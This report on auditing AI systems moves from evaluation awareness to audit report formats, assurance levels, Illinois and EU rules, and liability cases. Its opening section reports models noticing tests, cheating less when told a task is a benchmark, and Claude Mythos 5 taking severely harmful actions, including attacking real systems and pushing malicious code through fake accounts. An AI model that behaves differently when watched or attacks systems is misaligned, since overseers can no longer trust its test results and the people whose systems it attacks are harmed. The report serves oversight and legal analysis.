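Replays and planted aims both assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, which is less certain if the model can tell the difference. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, 凤凰网 reported. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

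The 96% is the share of runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, not the share in which it behaved differently. A model can consider the possibility without believing it, or believe it and act as it would anyway. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if the model's internal activity links awareness of a test to a concrete choice. By that measure, the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In it, cheema complains that Anthropic didn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

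An auditor can estimate how much a factor affects a model's behavior by changing only that factor. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they suggest that a test could understate Fable 5.2's cheating several times over if the model recognizes it as a test. The 34% may also be too low, since the model could have suspected a test even without the line.

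A model's suspicion that a situation is fake can also make its behavior worse. In Anthropic's recreation of the break-ins, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs it had written that at least part of the situation was fake. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, but it may take more risks if it thinks nobody real can get hurt. An auditor therefore can't correct for this suspicion by assuming that every test result is too favorable.

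Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence, even if the model wrote that nothing was real. The real incidents support this, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while it was attacking real systems. Good behavior is weaker evidence, but it counts for more if the model behaves equally well with and without hints of a test, and if logs from real use show the same pattern.

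This matters when judging whether newer models are safer. In the same recreation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, far fewer than Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such improvements come from better training or from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some evidence that training explains them, because the newer models also did less harm when they had concluded that the situation was fake.

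Replaying the real transcripts avoids part of the problem because their evidence came from real systems. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay and Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. The improvement wasn't uniform, though. At the point where the internal research model had started attacking its target's neighbors, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while Mythos 5.1 declined about three times in four. Each replay also lasted only one turn and began partway through another model's work.

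## What goes into an audit report, and who reads it?

After the replays, interviews and document searches, an auditor writes up the findings for people who have seen none of the evidence. The report gives a conclusion, the reasons for it and how confident the auditor is. Readers can easily confuse it with other documents about the same model, most of which come from the developer.

### Four documents about one model

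Anyone can read a system card, but the developer chose the tests, ran most of them and decided which results to print.

An evaluation report comes from an assessor. It records how a model did on a test, without deciding whether the developer kept its promises.

A technical file is a set of design and test records that a developer keeps for regulators. Regulators can demand to see it, but customers normally can't.

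In an audit report, an independent auditor compares claims or conduct with the evidence and signs a conclusion.

| Document | Who writes it | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | What the developer claimed when it released the model |
| Evaluation report | An assessor, inside or outside the developer | How a model or system did on a particular test |
| Technical file | The developer | How the developer says it built and tested the model |
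| Audit report | An independent auditor | Whether the evidence supports a claim, and how sure the auditor is |

In the invented audit, the developer's system card claimed a 99% refusal rate. The auditors reran the test and found 96% for some customers, a result that could have been an evaluation report on its own. The safety committee's minutes were in the developer's own files. The auditors compared all three sources only in the audit report, where they concluded that one of the developer's two claims was false.

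### What published documentation leaves out

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels. Anyone comparing two models would first have to work out which sections matched.

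They then scored 50 models on how much their public documents disclosed, giving the most weight to safety tests and critical risks. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI reached about 80%, but most developers scored below 60%. Language models did the reading and grading, which kept the total cost under $3. The scores measure whether a developer discussed a subject, not whether its statements were true. A system card that reported a 99% refusal rate could get full marks for that section even if the test had used a version no longer on sale.

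Many cards also leave out information that customers need. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards focus on the model and omit the rest of the system, including login controls, software updates, logging and how long the company keeps the logs. An auditor investigating a bad answer needs the logs first, so a customer would want to know before buying whether the company will keep them.

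Model cards also rarely report how much results change with the random seed or the settings that control a model's choice of words, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on testing generative models for fairness. Without that information, a reader who sees a 2-point gap between two models can't tell whether a second run would reverse it. This is a judgment about the format rather than a count of published cards, and the paper proposes its own replacement.

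### How sure is the auditor?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines such auditing as work by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. The proposal covers companies that develop such models, not an insurer that only uses one, though much of its advice would also suit a smaller audit.

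Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four assurance levels, which differ in what the auditor can see and how much they must take on the company's word. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of one system, switch off its filters and read a few internal documents. | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
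| 2, moderate | Months. The auditor also gets samples of training and test logs, safety documents, records of decisions and interviews across several departments. | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years. The auditor has full access to every model and can examine any process or decision. | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
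| 4, very high | Continuous. Several teams use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections. | Very little, apart from the absence of evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In the refusal-rate audit, a level 1 team could have found the 96% figure by querying the system. It would probably have needed the decision records available at level 2 to find out that the safety committee met after the release. Level 3 would allow the auditor to review such decisions while the company was making them. Level 4 is for cases where the reader assumes that the company will cheat if it can, such as checking compliance with an agreement between rival countries.

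A high assurance level doesn't mean a company is safe. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that its safeguards are very poor, and readers could be more confident in that conclusion than in a favorable one at level 1.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current practice was at level 1 and that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 2 might be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardizing the methods. METR's autumn review of Anthropic had some features of level 2, but it measured the pace of progress rather than checking a set of safety claims.

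Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that Level 1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other industries, but they include it because it is still better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. That is reasonable, but a buyer who sees the word "audit" may expect much more than three weeks of queries, so the report should state the level beside its conclusion. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that test or insure AI and could benefit from wider auditing.

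A correct finding can also mislead if a reader applies it to more than the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor may find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled, but the company's staff may use an internal model with wider permissions and fewer filters. Or the chatbot's login system may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, are stored on a poorly protected server. The report should therefore list what the auditor did not examine and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it.

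### A specimen record

The record below uses the home insurer's test of Model B to show what a reader needs to know about a single hallucination test. It keeps the earlier results and adds invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Model B, version of September 14, 2026 |
| Test dates | November 2 to 4, 2026 |
| Test setup | Instruction set 12, the insurer's policy database, no web access, medium reasoning effort, one attempt per question |
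| Sample | 400 questions from a random sample of calls about home policies, July to September 2026 |
| Answer key | Written by claims staff before the test, from the policies in force on November 1 |
| Result | 340 right, 8 wrong (2.0%), 52 declined |
| Grader | A model from a different developer, using the answer key |
| Grader's error | Staff rechecked all 21 answers it marked wrong and overturned 13. They found no errors in a random 200 of the 327 it marked right. |
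| 95% interval | 1.0% to 3.9% wrong, or up to 4.9% if the grader missed three errors |
| Exclusions | 31 questions that the policies do not answer, all calls in Spanish, all follow-up questions |
| Funder | The insurer, for a fixed fee. The developer paid nothing. |

The interval has two upper limits because staff did not recheck 127 of the 327 answers that the grader marked right. If three of the 327 were wrong, a random check of 200 would miss all three about 6% of the time. If four were wrong, it would miss all four about 2% of the time, so three is roughly the most that could plausibly remain. Adding those three to the 8 wrong answers already counted raises the upper limit from 3.9% to 4.9%.

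The exclusions could matter more than the grader. The assessor dropped 31 questions because the policies don't answer them, but a model is especially likely to make something up when the policies don't contain the answer. The question about the stolen bicycle was of this kind. If Model B had answered 10 of the 31 wrongly, it would have got 18 of 431 wrong, or 4.2%, more than twice the reported rate. A reader can see this problem only if the record lists the exclusions.

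The assessor should also keep every question, answer and grade. Brundage and colleagues say that other auditors with the full report and the same access should be able to reproduce the main steps and reach similar conclusions.

### When a finding lapses

A finding about an AI system can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If any of these conditions changes materially, the finding should lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor has reviewed it.

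They also want auditors to check each part of a company as often as it changes. Reviewing how the company makes decisions once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident should prompt its own review, and software should monitor the system's behavior continuously.

A finding tied only to a snapshot would have stayed in force in April 2026, when a new instruction made Claude Code worse.

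For Model B, the assessor could write that the finding lapses if the insurer changes the snapshot, the instructions or the search function, or adds a new kind of policy. The assessor could add that it also lapses if the model gives 17 or more wrong answers to a fresh set of 400 questions. If the true error rate is still 2%, a result that bad should happen in fewer than 1 in 200 tests. A test with this limit would detect a rise to 6% about 95% of the time, but a rise to 4% less than half the time.

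Financial auditors have accepted thresholds for when a change matters, but AI auditors have none for how much a system can change before a finding no longer applies. A threshold that is too strict lets every software update invalidate the finding, while one that is too loose leaves customers relying on a finding about a system that has since changed substantially. The auditor should at least set the threshold before seeing the next result.

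### One finding, three readers

An engineer, a customer and a judge need different information from the same test. The table summarizes the Model B finding for each reader in two sentences. It adds one more invented detail, that the search function had returned last year's policy in five of the eight errors.

| Reader | Finding |
|---|---|
| Engineer | The September 14 version with instruction set 12 gave 8 wrong answers to 400 questions, and in 5 of these the search function had returned last year's policy. Remove the old policies from the database, then replay cases 17, 58, 131, 204 and 377 to see whether the errors disappear. |
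| Manager or affected customer | In our test, the chatbot gave a wrong answer to about 2 in every 100 questions about home policies and passed another 13 to staff. Before you rely on an answer about what a policy covers, ask a member of staff to confirm it. |
| Court | From November 2 to 4, 2026, the undersigned assessor tested the system described in the annex and found 8 wrong answers to 400 questions, which is compatible with a true rate of 1.0% to 4.9% for questions of that kind. The test is not evidence of what the chatbot told the claimant on June 3, because the insurer was then using a different version. |

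Only the engineer needs to know the case numbers and which part of the system may be at fault. The wording leaves the cause open because the old policies were present in five errors, but nobody has yet shown that they caused those errors.

A manager or customer needs to know how often the system makes errors, in terms they can picture, and what they can do about them. Simplifying the results can introduce mistakes. If a chatbot answered 85% of questions correctly, declined 13% and got 2% wrong, calling it "98% accurate" would be inaccurate because that counts the declined questions as correct answers. An affected customer also needs to know what happened in their own conversation, which the auditor has to find in the log.

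A court needs to know who ran the test, when, on which version, and what the test can't prove. The auditor should attach the full record, because the other side's expert will look for weaknesses such as the 31 missing questions. How much weight the report carries depends on the rules of evidence.

Confidential material is another reason for separate versions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, its senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would attest that the summary was fair. The auditor would keep a record of the company's objections to the draft.

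### What Illinois requires

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an auditor every year if they train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and their revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

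These audits will examine how a developer manages catastrophic risks, not how often its models hallucinate. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents include a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction or escaping the control of its developer or user.

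The Act limits the audit to Section 10, which covers the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risk, its transparency reports and the truth of its statements about risk. The auditor doesn't have to check the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Law firms' summaries of the Act differ slightly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations, without limiting it to Section 10.

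The audit report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible
- the names of the people who took part in the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
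- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The Illinois General Assembly did not require audit reports to state an assurance level or the conditions under which their findings lapse. Readers will have to judge an audit's depth from the description of its methods, if the developer hasn't redacted that description.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

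DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act's text supports this, since developers can make the permitted redactions even when officials request access. But the Act also exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

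The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report "for as long as a frontier model is ...". Levi and colleagues shorten this to the life of the model plus five years, but "a frontier model" could mean either the model in the report or any of the developer's frontier models. If the developer withdraws the model in the report in 2030 but sells newer frontier models until 2040, it can destroy the report in 2035 under the first reading and in 2045 under the second. The audit covers a company rather than a single model, which gives some support to the second reading, and a cautious developer would follow it. The retention period for information redacted from other documents is simply five years.

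A developer that fails to get an audit, publish a required document or follow its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is also about what Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost, so the first penalty alone would give a developer little financial reason to pay for a thorough audit. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

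A system card can serve as the transparency report that the Act requires with each new model if it contains the required information, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers above the revenue threshold must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how involved outside evaluators were.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act relies more on technical files than on published audit reports. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists what the developer of a general-purpose model must give three groups. Regulators can ask for documents on how the developer trained and tested the model, including the test results. Companies that build the model into their own systems get enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models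 are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risks.

The information for companies that build on a model is the most useful of these to the insurer. The assessor could use it to learn which weaknesses the developer already knows about, but would still need to test the model on the insurer's own questions.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, getting access to models for testing and ordering corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

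Separate rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

| Who must keep technical documentation | Timetable |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
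| Providers of high-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | From December 2, 2027 |
| Providers of high-risk systems in regulated products | From August 2, 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly. But a system intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified documentation form.

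The file for a high-risk system must include much of what the specimen record contains. The European Commission's *Annex 4* page lists the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the measures of accuracy and the test logs. The people responsible must also date and sign every test report. Signatures make it easier to find out later who approved a weak test, but they don't ensure that the test was independent.

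artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* gives the retention period as 10 years, counted from when the provider puts the system on the market or into service. A file for a system launched in 2028 could therefore disappear in 2038 even if customers were still using the system. The Illinois period for audit reports starts only when deployment ends. For some systems, including those built by the developer of the underlying model, the EU's AI Office can order a company to keep whatever documents it needs to check compliance, and can appoint independent auditors to help it.

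## What does audit documentation do in a liability dispute?

Audit records can help either side in a lawsuit. If an insurer measured how often its chatbot gave wrong answers, the report is evidence that the insurer took care, but also that it knew about the errors. Which matters more depends on what the claimant has to prove and on what the insurer did after reading the report.

### What a claimant has to prove

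A person who sues a company for negligence normally has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, that the carelessness caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. In a product liability claim, they have to prove that the product was defective rather than that the company was careless. The two kinds of claim overlap in the United States, where courts often judge a product's design by asking whether a safer design was reasonably available.

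Different records are relevant to each point. The table uses the example of the home insurer's chatbot that wrongly told a customer the policy covered a stolen bicycle.

| Point to prove | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Duty | The chatbot's intended uses, its warnings, and who the insurer expected to rely on it |
| Carelessness or defect | Tests before launch, known errors, the fixes the insurer considered, minutes of the decision to launch |
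| Causation | The log of the conversation, the model snapshot, replays with and without the suspected fault |
| Loss | What the customer did because of the answer, such as not buying separate bicycle insurance |

The chatbot's average error rate bears mainly on carelessness, since it can't show what this customer was told.

Replays can help with causation, where the usual standard is "more likely than not". In the earlier example, the false answer appeared in 70 of 100 replays with last year's policy and in 4 of 100 with the current one. If other causes produce the false answer equally often in both cases, the old policy accounts for 66 of every 70 false answers, so there is about a 94% chance that it caused this one. That points to the insurer, which left the old policy there, rather than to the model's developer. If the counts had been 6 and 4, the chance would be only a third, and the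 claimant would need other evidence.

A US federal judge also decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court included a method's known or potential error rate among the factors to consider. An auditor who used a model to grade outputs and never measured the model's error rate could have trouble getting the results admitted.

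### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither set of rules. A correction in May 2026 brought them under the new directive.

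The directive counts software as a product. According to *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. The maker of a product and the maker of a defective component can both be liable, and neither can exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

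Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work; and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. A person whose AI agent deleted the family photographs might have a claim. The customer with the stolen bicycle would not, because a false promise of cover causes none of these kinds of damage. That customer would have to rely on contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves to each country. The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI and negligence but withdrew them in 2025.

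It is also unclear whether false information can make software defective. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper's health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. A developer could compare its chatbot's medical advice to the column. The claimant could reply that the chatbot is software, which the directive covers, and that it produced the harmful answer in normal use. The claimant's argument seems stronger when the error comes from a fault in the system, such as a search function that returns the wrong patient's record.

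#### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a clear audit report could be more useful than thousands of pages of logs.

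The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes that the product is defective if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances
- the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect, for example because the technology is complex, and shows that a defect is likely

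The last presumption can apply even after full disclosure, and can also cover causation. The company can try to rebut any of the four.

A company that ran no tests would not trigger the first presumption by failing to disclose results, because it would have none to disclose. But it would also have little evidence to rebut the fourth presumption. The second will be less useful to claimants against many high-risk AI systems until the AI Act's postponed rules begin to apply in December 2027.

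A company can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at launch or while the company still controlled the product. An audit that found the defect during that time would defeat this argument, even if managers never read it. A company normally has a defense if the defect arose after launch, but not if the company caused it through a software update or by failing to supply one needed for safety. The auditor therefore needs a dated history of every change.

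A claimant has three years to sue after learning, or having reason to learn, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's launch. Providers of high-risk AI systems must also keep their technical files for ten years, but the right lasts 25 years for injuries that take years to appear, so a provider could lawfully destroy its file long before the last possible claim.

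#### Status in member states

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

National laws will also differ on defects that nobody could have discovered. The new directive lets countries keep existing rules that make companies liable for them, and Finland and Luxembourg had such rules under the 1985 directive. The 1985 directive's rules still apply to products launched before the new ones take effect. If a developer released one model in November 2026 and another in January 2027, two customers with the same injury could have different rights depending on which model they used.

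### Disputes about accuracy

The best-known dispute over an advertised hallucination rate involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes and summaries. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals used its products. The Office of the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company in September 2024 (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*). The state alleged that the figure was "likely inaccurate" and might have broken its deceptive trade practices law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

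Pieces paid nothing under the settlement, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. But if it advertises figures such as its hallucination rate, the five-year agreement requires it to explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or to hire an independent auditor to substantiate them. It must also tell customers about known limitations that could harm patients. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

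A severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to prove. A company would first have to define "severe". By the rule of three, it would then have to check about 300,000 independent outputs and find no severe hallucinations to claim that rate with 95% confidence. Pieces had produced 5.4 million inpatient summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate applied to each summary, 1 in 100,000 would mean 54 summaries with a severe hallucination, while 1 in 1,000 would mean 5,400.

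The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought similar cases. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general content. The company had developed the model for academic writing. In August 2025, the FTC finalized an order that bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 under an order finalized in February 2025, after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how much testing would have been enough.

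#### False statements by chatbots

Jake Moffatt, the claimant in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow discounts after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.

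A tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, while the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The decision did not rely on a measured error rate. A test wouldn't have changed what the chatbot told Moffatt, but without one Air Canada had little evidence that it had taken care.

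OpenAI presented evidence of its work to reduce hallucinations in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. The radio host Mark Walters had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, the journalist did not believe the statement, and Walters had shown neither negligence nor any loss. Walters offered nothing to show that OpenAI had fallen below a reasonable standard of care. He argued instead that releasing a system known to invent facts was careless in itself. The judge rejected this argument because, if it were accepted, no amount of care would be enough.

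The decision is less helpful to a company that knows about a specific error it could fix. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, but that is different from knowing that a chatbot misquotes one clause of a policy because the database still contains last year's version.

Evidence of care may not help if the claimant only wants the company to stop repeating a falsehood. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. Under German law, a claimant can get such an order without proving fault.

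*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a chatbot's design rather than false statements. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about the app's design proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app was defective.

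### When the company knew about the errors

Suppose the home insurer tests its chatbot on 500 questions and finds 20 wrong answers, or 4%. It launches the chatbot anyway and expects 100,000 questions a year. At the same error rate, about 4,000 answers a year would be wrong. If each wrong answer costs customers $75 on average, the expected harm is $300,000 a year.

Judge Learned Hand suggested a way to assess such decisions in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A precaution's burden is *B*, the probability of the harm it would prevent is *P*, and the size of that harm is *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

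*B* < *P* × *L*

When there are many small losses, the right-hand side becomes the total harm the precaution would prevent in a year. The insurer has two options, and the second would catch the errors that remain after the first.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Wrong answers prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove old policies and send disputed cover questions to staff | $120,000 | 3,000 | $225,000 |
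| Have staff check every answer as well | $500,000 | 1,000 | $75,000 |

By this test, the insurer is careless if it skips the first precaution, which costs $40 for each wrong answer it prevents, but not if it skips the second, which costs $500.

The 4% rate has a 95% interval of 2.6% to 6.1%. If the first precaution still prevents three-quarters of the errors, it prevents between about $146,000 and $343,000 of harm, so even the low end exceeds its cost. The estimate of $75 per error matters more, because the precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents if the true average were below $40. The insurer should keep the evidence for that estimate as well as the test results.

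If the insurer took the first precaution and recorded why it rejected the second, its documents would support a defense. If it filed the report and did nothing, the same documents would show that the insurer knew about the errors and could have prevented most of them at a lower cost than the harm they caused. In some US courts, the documents could also support punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim.

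Weighing the cost of safety against lives can look bad to a jury even if the calculation is correct, especially when people die. Ford's crash tests had revealed a weakness in the Pinto's fuel system that the company could have reduced for a few dollars per car. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who suffered severe burns, and the judge cut the award to $3.5 million. In experiments published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to impose harsher punishments on companies that had made this kind of calculation. The insurer's $75 errors are less likely to provoke strong emotions, but a developer of medical software should expect jurors to react this way.

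A company might avoid measuring its chatbot's error rate so that a claimant has less evidence of what managers knew. The claimant's expert could still calculate the rate from the chatbot's logs, and a court could decide that a reasonable company would have done so first. The argument for testing is strong if the company is willing to act on the results, but a test report it ignores could leave it worse off in court than no report.

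A company that finds an error after an incident also shouldn't delay the repair for fear of admitting fault. US federal courts don't allow a later repair as proof of negligence or a defect, although a claimant can sometimes use it for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was possible if the company disputes this. Many of these courts admit the investigation that led to the repair, which is one reason companies involve lawyers.

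### Auditing through lawyers

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product rule gives some protection to material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Companies sometimes have their lawyers hire the auditor so that one or both of these protections cover the findings. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a claimant can still ask for the chatbot's logs and question its engineers.

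Hiring the auditor through a lawyer doesn't always keep the report from the other side in a lawsuit. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would probably have commissioned a similar one without a lawsuit. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and had treated the initial fee as a business expense. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. An AI developer that audits every release would have trouble arguing that any one audit was done for a lawsuit.

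A company usually can't cite the favorable parts of a privileged audit as proof of care and withhold the rest, so it has to choose between keeping the audit secret and using it in its defense. The audits Illinois will require from 2028 will be especially hard to keep privileged, because developers must publish a redacted copy.

Privilege can also make the audit worse. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of people who deal with data breaches and found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing a report or making recommendations. Opponents then had less to use, but the company's engineers also had less to learn from. One compromise is to run two investigations, as the retailer Target did after its 2013 data breach. One team finds and repairs the fault in the ordinary way, while another advises the lawyers. This costs more, but the engineers get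 a written account of what went wrong.

### Can people sue the auditor?

A client can sue a careless auditor for breach of contract, though the contract often caps the amount. Other people who relied on the report have a harder time suing. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had carelessly certified the balance sheet of a company that was in fact insolvent. New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue them for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He left open a claim for fraud, which could include certifying something as true without real knowledge of it.

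Many US states now allow somewhat more claims. In those states, an auditor can be liable to a limited group of people who rely on the report for the kind of decision it was meant to inform, if the auditor knew the client would give it to them. Suppose the home insurer tells its auditor that it will show the Model B report to an underwriter, who will use it to price a policy. If careless work caused a loss, the underwriter could probably sue, but a rival insurer that obtained a copy and bought the same model probably couldn't. Naming the intended readers and purpose in the report therefore affects who can sue.

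Certifiers can also face claims from people who suffer physical harm. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality procedures of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier has no general duty to examine the products or make unannounced visits, but must act on evidence that the products may break the rules. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent. An AI auditor who reviews only a developer's procedures could face a similar claim if they ignore signs that the model is dangerous.

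### Safe harbors and new liability bills

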